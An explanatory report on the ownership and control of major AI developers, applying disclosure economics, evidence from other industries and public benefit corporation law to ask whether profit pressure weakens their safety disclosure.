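# Ownership, Investor Pressure and Safety Disclosure at AI Companies

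## Who owns the AI developers, and what they are asked to disclose

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, so developers raise money from investors, who expect a return. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised more than $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Some developers also warn that their products could do catastrophic harm. Anthropic has warned that AI could kill up to 8 billion people, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* discusses this possibility alongside how the company chooses its directors.

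Outsiders who want to know how dangerous a model is depend largely on what its developer publishes, and the developer makes money by selling the model. Several developers have adopted unusual ownership structures to keep profit from determining their safety decisions. People disagree about whether the pursuit of profit makes developers less open about danger and, if it does, whether these structures make any difference.

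### Shares, votes and directors

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder, called a shareholder or stockholder, has a claim on part of the profits and usually a vote at the annual meeting. Shareholders in a private company sell their shares by private agreement. After the company's initial public offering (IPO), anyone can buy shares on an exchange such as Nasdaq.

Stockholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees risk. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, described a fairly typical arrangement for overseeing risk in its annual statement to stockholders. Management assesses risks across the company every year and reports to the board and its committees. In October 2025, the board added a risk and compliance committee.

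Directors have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its stockholders. This means not using their position for their own gain and informing themselves before they decide. They may spend money on safety whenever they can reasonably think that it serves the company over time, but they have much less legal protection for a sacrifice that would never pay off for stockholders.

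A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and looking after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

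Many technology companies have multi-class shares, meaning that some shares carry more votes, or different votes, than others, so an investor's share of the votes need not match the money they put in. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Class B therefore made up 13.5% of the shares but carried 3,424 million of 5,620 million votes, or 61%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of Class B, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

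Large investors tend to dislike unequal voting rights. In a June letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) argued that boards should not grant decision-making rights out of proportion to economic ownership. Founders answer that they know the mission best and need protection from impatient shareholders. Both could be right, because unequal votes protect a careless founder from worried investors just as well as they protect a cautious founder from investors who want speed.

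### Who controls the five developers

This was the position at the start of December 2026:

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Do its shares trade publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director | No |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of seven directors; stockholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote | Yes, since November 2026 |
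| Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | Conventional for-profit corporation | Alphabet's stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes | Yes (Alphabet) |
| Meta | Conventional for-profit corporation (Delaware) | Stockholders, every year; Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes | Yes |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Conventional for-profit corporation (Texas) | Class B shares, most of them Elon Musk's, elect a majority; all stockholders elect the rest | Yes (SpaceX), since June 2026 |

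OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and reorganised in October 2025. Its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) states that the nonprofit's board alone can appoint directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, for as long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of stock. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 1 that the company had moved its share offering, planned for 2026, to the first half of 2027.

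Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three seats, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on the day trading began.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk's Class B shares let him control who is elected to a majority of the board seats, and he also controls who is elected to the rest as long as he holds most of the combined votes. WXXI News' *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026) put his share of the votes at roughly 85%.

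Ordinary investors therefore cannot replace the board at any of the five if whoever controls it objects. Alphabet comes closest to allowing this, since neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone and the two would have to vote together. Independent directors do little to change this. All of Meta's 2026 nominees except Zuckerberg count as independent under the exchange's rules, yet Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) also describes Zuckerberg as the "largest and controlling shareholder", whose votes can elect or remove any of them.

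If investors put pressure on these companies, they mostly do it by means other than voting, most obviously through the next funding round. In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and EconoTimes reported that the company cut its targets to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company raising money this way has good reason to care what investors think, even though none of them can remove a director. Alphabet and Meta can pay for far more out of existing profits, but even Alphabet, which expects to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects this year, arranged to sell $10 billion of new shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the Miami Herald reported.

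The people in control also differ in what they stand to gain. The Trust and the OpenAI Foundation are mission guardians, meaning that they hold power over a company in order to protect its mission and were not chosen by investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The Foundation, by contrast, owned 26% of OpenAI's PBC when the reorganisation closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion by the figures in OpenAI's *Our structure*. Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin are free of investors' control but still have a financial interest in the share price.

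### Why the harm may fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost, such as the harm from factory smoke, that falls on people outside the company and so does not reduce its profit. An AI accident could also impose such costs. Suppose that $1 billion of extra testing would prevent, on average, $5 billion of damage, of which $4.5 billion would fall on people outside the company. The testing would be worth it for society, but a company that considers only its own profit will skip it, because it would spend $1 billion to save itself $500 million.

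Limited liability makes the problem worse, because stockholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its stockholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, and the victims or the public would bear the rest. As the possible damage grows beyond the company's value, stockholders bear a smaller share of it, so their financial reason to prevent it does not grow with the harm.

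Publishing a warning also splits the harms and benefits unevenly. The developer loses sales, launches later or draws the attention of regulators, while much of the benefit goes to users who take precautions, governments that prepare, and rival laboratories that check their own models for the same fault.

Fines, damages and higher insurance premiums shift costs back onto the company, and the more of them it expects, the closer its interest comes to the public's. A PBC's directors may also weigh harm to outsiders for its own sake, without first showing that it will hurt profits.

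### What developers publish about safety

Safety disclosure here means what a developer publishes about its AI systems' risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. Most of it comes in four forms.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do when it finds them. Stokel-Walker reported that under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A framework consists mostly of promises, which readers can check only against what the company does later.

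A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Any test results that the developer publishes appear there. The developer chooses which tests to run and how much detail to include.

Incident reports cover what went wrong in practice, such as a criminal misusing a model or a model taking actions nobody had authorised. They are awkward to publish, and outsiders often cannot tell when one is missing.

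Outside evaluations are tests by people who do not work for the developer. They carry more weight than a company's account of itself, but their weight depends on how much of the system the evaluators could examine, how long they had to test it, and whether they could publish without the company's permission.

Companies with public shareholders have a second set of duties, which legislators wrote for investors. They must file quarterly and annual reports. Before an IPO, a company must also issue a prospectus, the disclosure document for the offering, which in the United States forms part of a registration statement called Form S-1. These documents must disclose material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. A flaw that could bring ruinous lawsuits is material, but one that harms many people may not be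 if they could never trace the harm to the company. Materiality also depends on the size of the company's other businesses. A problem with AI models that would be serious for Anthropic's investors might be minor for those of Alphabet or SpaceX, which have large businesses of other kinds.

OpenAI is still private and does not yet file such reports. Speaking about OpenAI, the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little.

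### The claim that profit undermines disclosure, and the reply

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the broadest version of the charge. It compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different legal forms, all three resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of financial interest. Anthropic's draft prospectus is only weak evidence against this sweeping claim. It contained a warning that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning doesn't show that Anthropic has made any such decision.

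The charge that profit weakens safety disclosure is easier to test in parts. Profit might reduce what a company looks for, what it publishes about its findings, or what it promises and does. Each possibility needs its own evidence.

Looking for dangers in an AI system takes money and staff time, can delay a launch, and creates a written record that a lawyer may later obtain. To find out whether the profit motive discourages companies from looking, it would help to know how many people and how much computing power a company gives to testing, and whether outsiders keep finding dangers that it missed.

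Judging how fully a company publishes the results it already has requires comparing its internal findings with its public ones, which usually takes a lawsuit, a leak or an evaluator with inside access. Counting the risks in a system card is a poor substitute, because a company that tests thoroughly has more problems to report, and one that barely tests can publish everything it knows and still tell readers almost nothing.

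Promises are the easiest of the three to check, since anyone can compare an old text with a new one, and both with the company's conduct. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. xAI continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025. Nevada requires benefit corporations to produce annual benefit reports, so xAI also gave up a duty to disclose. These events do not show that profit was the motive. A record of kept promises also means little without knowing how much a company promised, since a company that never made this commitment could not have dropped it.

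The counterargument is that investors, customers and courts reward candour. Investors who cannot judge a risk will offer less for the shares, businesses that build products on a model need to know where it fails, and a company that keeps quiet about a danger may later be held liable for it. On this view, raising money from the public should encourage candour. Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) notes that listing exposes AI companies to scrutiny they escaped as private firms. But that scrutiny is mainly financial. The analysts quoted in the article wanted to know whether the companies can make a profit.

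Meta's troubles over children's safety on social media are better evidence for the reply, though they do not concern AI models. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues, reported while seeking other shareholders' votes that Meta's stock fell 8% after verdicts in early test cases, and that more than 2,407 related cases were active in March 2026. That month, a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against such claims. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings.

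So costs that began outside the company did eventually reach it, and investors noticed. But they arrived late, and the most that Meta agreed to pay is less than its reported operating income for the first three months of 2026 alone, which was $22.9 billion. It is also unclear whether other companies will conclude that they should find problems early and admit them, or that it is safer not to do internal research on harm because it ends up in front of a jury.

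## When a profit-seeking company reveals bad news: theory and evidence from other industries

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a company will publish bad news it already has, and when it will look for bad news in the first place. They start from the surprising result that, under certain conditions, a company that cares only about profit will publish everything it knows, even if no law requires it to.

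### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie on the label but can leave it vague or blank. If the label promises "at least six apples", buyers can work out that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

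The argument also works for companies and investors. Suppose a company's quality, v, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, where quality means the safety of its product. Investors pay v for a company whose quality they know. For a company that stays silent, they pay the average quality of all the silent companies. If no company publishes its quality, investors pay 0.5 for each, so any company above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those companies publish, the average among the silent ones falls to 0.25, so companies between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. The average then falls to 0.125, and this continues until only a company with v = 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

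*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The paper proves that the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", which makes disclosing everything relevant the salesman's best strategy. If AI developers were in this position, investors would treat a missing test result as a failed test, and a law against lying would be enough to get all the results published.

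The result holds only if somebody can check the claims. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "Our model is safe" is the same type of claim, but at least someone with access to the model can check its score on a named test. The result also depends on how much a reader can absorb. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces. The buyer knows that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but not how bad they are. A developer that chooses which results go into a short summary can also report only the most favourable ones.

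### When publishing has a cost

Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 asked what happens if disclosure costs the company something. Rivals may learn from it, for example. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, links such costs to competition in the product market. For an AI developer, disclosure might also delay a launch or draw a regulator's attention.

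Call the cost c, and let t be the quality at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it ends up with t − c. If it stays silent, investors group it with all the companies between 0 and t and pay their average, t/2. Setting the two equal gives

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

With c = 0.2, every company below 0.4 stays silent, which is 40% of them. With c at 0.5 or above, nobody publishes anything.

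In this example, investors offer 0.2 for each silent company, which is what those companies are worth on average, so they do not overpay overall. But they cannot tell a company worth 0.05 from one worth 0.35. This matters little to an investor with shares in many companies, since the errors average out, but someone living near the worst company's factory would want to know which company it is.

So far investors have cared about safety in full. As the example of the $1 billion testing programme showed, they may care about only the part of the harm that reaches the company. Suppose that the share price reflects safety with weight w, so that a company of known quality v fetches w × v. The company at the threshold now compares wt − c with wt/2, which gives

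t = 2c/w.

If c stays at 0.2 and w is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.8, and 80% of companies stay silent. In the testing example, 90% of the damage fell on outsiders, so w is 0.1, and a disclosure cost of 0.05 would be enough to keep every company silent.

In this model, indifference to outsiders causes silence only when disclosure has a cost. If disclosure is free, t is zero for any positive w, because even a slightly higher price is worth having. Low w makes companies more sensitive to the cost of disclosing, so cutting that cost, for instance with a standard format for test results, does the most good where investors care least, as long as some companies are still publishing.

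### When nobody can tell who has tested

Unravelling also requires investors to know that the company has something to disclose. Milgrom noted that the 1981 model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing this assumption but did not pursue it. Dye did so in 1985, followed by Jung and Kwon in their 1988 paper, *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. *Not Only What But also When*, a later paper on the timing of disclosure, gives the example of drug companies, which may hold clinical trial results that investors have not seen.

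Suppose each company has test results with probability p, disclosure is free, and a company without results cannot prove that it has none. Two groups stay silent. A share 1 − p of all companies have no results, and their average quality is 0.5. A share p × t have results below the threshold and hide them, and their average quality is t/2. The price of a silent company is the average over both groups, and at the threshold it must equal t:

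t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. With p = 0.5 this becomes t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Out of every 100 companies, 50 have no results, about 21 hide bad ones and 29 publish. Investors would be wrong to assume the worst about a silent company, since seven in ten silent companies have no results. The rest are hiding bad results, and they benefit when investors don't assume the worst. Hiding becomes harder as testing becomes more common, with the threshold falling to 0.24 when p is 0.9 and to 0.09 when p is 0.99.

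Bad news from other sources can also lead managers to disclose results they had withheld. If investors learn something alarming on their own, a silent company's share price falls, and managers who were hiding a mediocre result may publish it to show that things are less bad than investors feared. Jung and Kwon note that such a disclosure reveals that the managers had the information all along.

Like investors, readers of a system card often cannot easily tell why information is missing. If the card gives no result for some danger, the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and not liked the result. A rule requiring developers to list every test they had run, even without the scores, would stop them from passing off a withheld result as a test they never ran.

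### Why it can pay not to test

The calculation above took p as given, but a company decides whether to test. With p still at 0.5, a company that does not test gets a price of 0.41, the same as any company that publishes no result. A company that tests can publish a result above 0.41 and hide one below it, so its price averages 0.59. The test is therefore worth about 0.17 to the company, and a company that cares only about its price will not run a test that costs more than that. If investors give safety half weight, the value of the test also halves, to 0.09.

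Much of that value comes from being able to withhold a bad result. A company that expected every result to become public would get 0.5 on average, only 0.09 more than it would get for staying silent.

Making testing visible does not solve this. Suppose investors can see which companies have tested. As with the apple box, they would assume the worst of a tested company that stayed silent, so those companies have to publish their results and are valued at 0.5 on average. A company that has visibly not tested is also valued at 0.5, because investors don't suspect it of hiding anything. Companies therefore gain nothing on average from testing, and lose money if it costs anything. So a rule that developers must list their tests would stop them hiding results, but could also lead them to run fewer tests unless it required some minimum.

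The model leaves out an important reason to test, which is that a company can fix the problems it finds. Customers largely determine whether a safer product earns enough to pay for the repairs.

### Do customers pay for safety?

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, made the classic argument that sellers who expect future prices above their costs will keep quality high to protect those future profits. This summary of their argument comes from Rasmusen (1989), *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*.

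Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from customers who would leave if they found its product unsafe. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $20 billion today. Skipping safety work would save a one-time $5 billion. The developer does the work if customers are sure to find out, but if there is only a 20% chance that they do, the expected loss is $4 billion and skipping the work is more profitable.

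The argument is therefore strongest for faults that customers notice and that harm them directly. A bank whose AI model leaks account details will find out and may change supplier. But it has little commercial reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it would learn nothing about that from using the product.

Grossman suggested that when buyers cannot check quality in advance, sellers can offer a warranty that pays out if the product breaks down. Buyers then become suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for the damage its models cause. But the people harmed may not be customers, and limited liability caps how much the developer would have to pay.

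### Where financial pressure made things worse

Researchers have tested the link between money and safety in industries that are better documented than AI. Most of these studies measure how much harm occurred and provide less evidence about how candid the companies were.

Stock analysts forecast each listed company's quarterly earnings, and even a small miss can make the share price fall sharply. eBay's share price fell 22% when it missed analysts' forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether companies that narrowly avoid a miss do so partly by putting their workers' safety at risk. They matched company accounts to injury records from the US workplace safety agency for 2002 to 2011, covering 868 companies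 and more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual worksites. They suspected a company of straining to meet the forecast if its earnings matched it or beat it by no more than two cents a share.

The median at those companies was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After controls, their injury rate was 5% to 15% higher. Injuries at those companies also rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

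This is only a correlation, and a rush of orders might lead a company both to hit its forecast and to overwork its staff. But booming sales should also be common among companies that beat their forecasts comfortably, and injuries were lower at those companies. The link was also weaker where injuries cost the company more, which was the case in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance, in heavily unionised industries, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records, so the weaker link at government contractors is some evidence that customers can improve safety by checking for it.

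Pollution is closer to the AI case because outsiders bear the harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study that found that toxic releases were 15% higher when US companies were close to their earnings targets than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) has stronger evidence on cause and effect. It studies private equity funds, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. The data cover about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States between 2000 and 2017, and 4.2 million patients on short stays under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of the homes in 128 deals.

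The homes took in healthier patients after the buyouts, so a simple before-and-after comparison, which shows deaths rising by only 2%, is misleading. Because patients tend to choose a home near where they live, the researchers instead compared patients who lived relatively close to a private-equity home with those who lived relatively far from one. The nearer half had a 24% chance of entering such a home, compared with 4% for the farther half, but the two groups were otherwise very similar. By this comparison, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11%. Over twelve years, that implies about 22,500 additional deaths.

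Hours worked by nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, fell by 3%. The homes' official star ratings also fell, but earlier research had found that patients respond weakly or not at all to such ratings. The declines in quality were concentrated in homes that got more of their revenue from Medicare. In this market, then, someone other than the patient paid much of the bill, and a published safety measure had little effect on customers' choices.

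All of these homes were for-profit before and after the buyouts, so the study compares stronger profit incentives with weaker ones and does not directly test the effect of nonprofit control. Private equity also does not always make things worse. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2020 study in which worker safety improved in the two years after private equity funds bought listed companies. The buyouts freed managers from quarterly forecasts, and the new owners may have wanted a clean record to show the next buyer.

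### Where profit may have helped

From the late 1990s, regulated utilities in the United States sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences to compare the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. Safety improved at the reactors with new owners even though they also generated more electricity, contrary to critics' expectation that the new owners would cut corners.

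In a London School of Economics blog article, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. This is probably because a reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of shutdown costs its owner a lot of profit. A regulated utility could pass more of its costs on to customers, so it had less to lose from a shutdown.

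Lei and Tsai (2019) rechecked the result for unplanned emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement is in dispute, but neither side reports that the sales made reactors less safe.

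Hausman also warned that the result relies on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. That power gave owners who wanted to avoid shutdowns a reason to care about safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and plants notify it immediately of serious events, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*.

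### How much of this applies to AI

| Industry | Who bears the harm | What outsiders can observe | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and warehouses | Employees | Injuries that employers report | A federal agency collects the records; insurers and some customers look at them |
| Nursing homes | Patients | Deaths, and star ratings that few patients act on | The government sets care standards and pays most of the bills |
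| Nuclear plants | Owners, through lost output; workers and neighbours | Malfunctions, but not the risk of a catastrophe | Resident inspectors, and a regulator that can close the plant |
| AI developers | Customers for everyday faults; mostly outsiders for a catastrophe | Everyday faults, but dangerous capabilities mainly through testing | No US equivalent of the resident nuclear inspectors |

Some of the conditions that protected safety in other industries also apply to AI developers. Many of their customers are businesses that can compare products and switch, which a frail patient leaving hospital can hardly do. A developer that has spent billions of dollars training a model also loses a lot if it is forced to withdraw the model, much as a reactor's owner does when the reactor is idle. But without an inspector, the developer usually decides whether to withdraw the model, and the revenue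 it would lose is then a reason to keep selling, especially if a rival would take the customers.

Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and now Anthropic face pressure from earnings forecasts, though founders who control the votes can survive a bad quarter more easily than most managers. OpenAI has no quarterly forecasts to meet, but it does need to raise money. A 2016 study by Cohn and Wardlaw, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found higher injury rates at companies with strained cash flow or rising debt. Hausman similarly worried that owners of reactors close to permanent closure might skip repairs because they had few future profits to protect. On this evidence, a developer that is short of money deserves more concern than a profitable one. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies lost value when injuries rose, so investors did not ignore the harm.

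None of these studies can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe, which is what people fear most from AI. Hausman had to assume that small malfunctions and large accidents are correlated. This is plausible for reactors, where a serious accident often begins with a minor fault, but less obvious for AI, since a model that rarely makes mistakes for ordinary users might also be more useful to someone planning an attack.

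Companies can also get better at reporting incidents without becoming safer. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers of French nuclear stations comply more closely with the rules on reporting incidents but did not make them take more care. If the same holds for AI, a developer that comes under closer scrutiny may report more incidents even though its models are no more or less dangerous than before.

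## What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

The economic models of disclosure assume that a company cares only about its share price. The directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider outsiders, so in principle they could publish a warning even if investors would rather they didn't. How much this matters depends on what the law requires of directors and who can sue them if they don't comply.

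Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, after lobbying by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social conduct, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Delaware's version, which took effect on August 1, 2013, governs Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company.

### The duty to balance

Eight short sections of the Delaware Code, titled *Public Benefit Corporations*, set the rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. The benefit can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on someone or something other than the stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. It does not have to be measurable.

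A vaguely stated public benefit does little to constrain a company's directors. Professor Dammann, who teaches corporate law at the University of Texas, told Engadget that a company dedicated to a very broad version of the public good can defend every decision. Anthropic's stated benefit, responsible AI development for humanity's long-term good, is very broad. Its directors could cite it to justify either releasing a powerful model quickly, so that a careful company stays ahead, or holding the model back.

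The board must balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the stated benefit, but the statute does not weight or rank them. In the earlier example, a $1 billion testing programme would save the company $500 million and outsiders $4.5 billion. A PBC's board may approve the programme for the outsiders' sake, or it may consider the outsiders and still decide that the stockholders' net loss of $500 million matters more.

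Either decision would probably survive in court. The statute treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A judge would therefore consider whether the directors studied the question, had a personal conflict, or made a wholly unreasonable choice. The judge would not decide whether they struck the right balance.

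Owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest here. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can vote on an expensive safety measure and still be legally disinterested. Unless the charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the three interests have not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones.

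### The statement to stockholders

At least once every two years, a Delaware PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must set out the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, objective facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company does not have to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

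Published accounts sometimes get these duties wrong. Delaware's statute requires reports "biennially", or every two years, but the law firm Goodwin wrote "biannually", which normally means twice a year, in *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020). Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Benefit Corporations*, a company assesses itself using a standard that an independent body developed, and it does not need an audit. The Decoder incorrectly reported in *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* that Nevada requires an outsider to assess benefit corporations annually.

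Nevada's law is still stricter than Delaware's in most respects:

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Required purpose | At least one specific benefit, which the company names | A material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole |
| How often the company reports | At least every two years | Every year |
| Who receives the report | Stockholders | Stockholders, and the public through the company's website |
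| Standard for the report | The board's own | One developed by an independent body |
| Admission of failure | An assessment of the company's success | The board must state whether the company materially failed to pursue its purpose, and how |
| Who can sue over the purpose | Holders of 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, of $2 million in stock if that is less | The company, a director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone the charter authorises |
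| Vote needed to drop the status | A majority of the outstanding shares | Two-thirds of every class of shares |

A Nevada company must also describe any circumstances that hindered it from creating the benefit. This is fairly close to a duty to report bad news, but the company can omit "proprietary information" from the published version, and an AI developer might well argue that this covers its test results.

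### Who can sue, and for what

Delaware stockholders who think the board has failed to balance the three interests can sue only if they own enough stock, alone or as a group. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the offering, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Two per cent of the company would cost $30 billion. But for a listed company the threshold is the lesser of 2% and $2 million in market value, and

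$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

A single wealthy investor could hold that many shares, as could 241 people together with 100 each. That is a little over one millionth of the company. The number required depends on the share price on the day of the suit, so if the price halved, the plaintiffs would need about 48,200.

The $2 million alternative does not apply to unlisted companies. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was recently seeking, its stockholders would need $25 billion worth of shares to sue. Going public therefore makes a PBC's balancing duty much easier to enforce, at least in principle.

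Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must also normally have owned stock when the board made the decision they object to. A campaigner who reads about a reckless launch and then buys $2 million of shares is too late to bring a derivative suit over it.

It is also unclear what a successful plaintiff would gain. The Delaware statute sets the threshold for suing but lists no remedies. In a derivative suit, any damages go to the company, and a decision that put profit ahead of the public may well have made the company money, leaving it with no loss to recover. A court order blocking the decision or making the board reconsider it would be more useful. Nevada's law rules out damages against the company for failing to create a benefit, though a court can make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the defendant had no justification for breaking the law.

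The $2 million threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty. On the statute's wording, a stockholder with a few shares could still sue over a missing biennial statement. For obtaining disclosure, this may be more practical than a balancing-duty suit, though the stockholder would only get a statement written to the board's own standards.

A member of the public has none of these rights. If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence, as it could sue any company. But it could not sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight, because under the statute they owe no duty to the people the balance is meant to protect. Directors owe no such duty under Nevada law either.

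Public officials do not automatically enforce a PBC's purpose either. With a charity, a state attorney general can enforce the directors' duty to pursue its purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, pointed out in 2025 that a PBC has no such safeguard by default. But an attorney general with other leverage can bargain for one. After long negotiations over OpenAI's conversion, Delaware's attorney general announced that the company had committed to a structure requiring "primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025).

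### Dropping the status

A Delaware company can also stop being a PBC. Until 2020 this required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. An amendment that year lowered the threshold to a majority, as Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explained. That is the usual standard for changing a charter, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The amendment was meant to make it easier for companies to become PBCs, but it also made it easier for them to stop being PBCs. A charter can set a higher threshold. Otherwise, the board and a majority of the votes can end the status, and the people it was supposed to benefit have no say.

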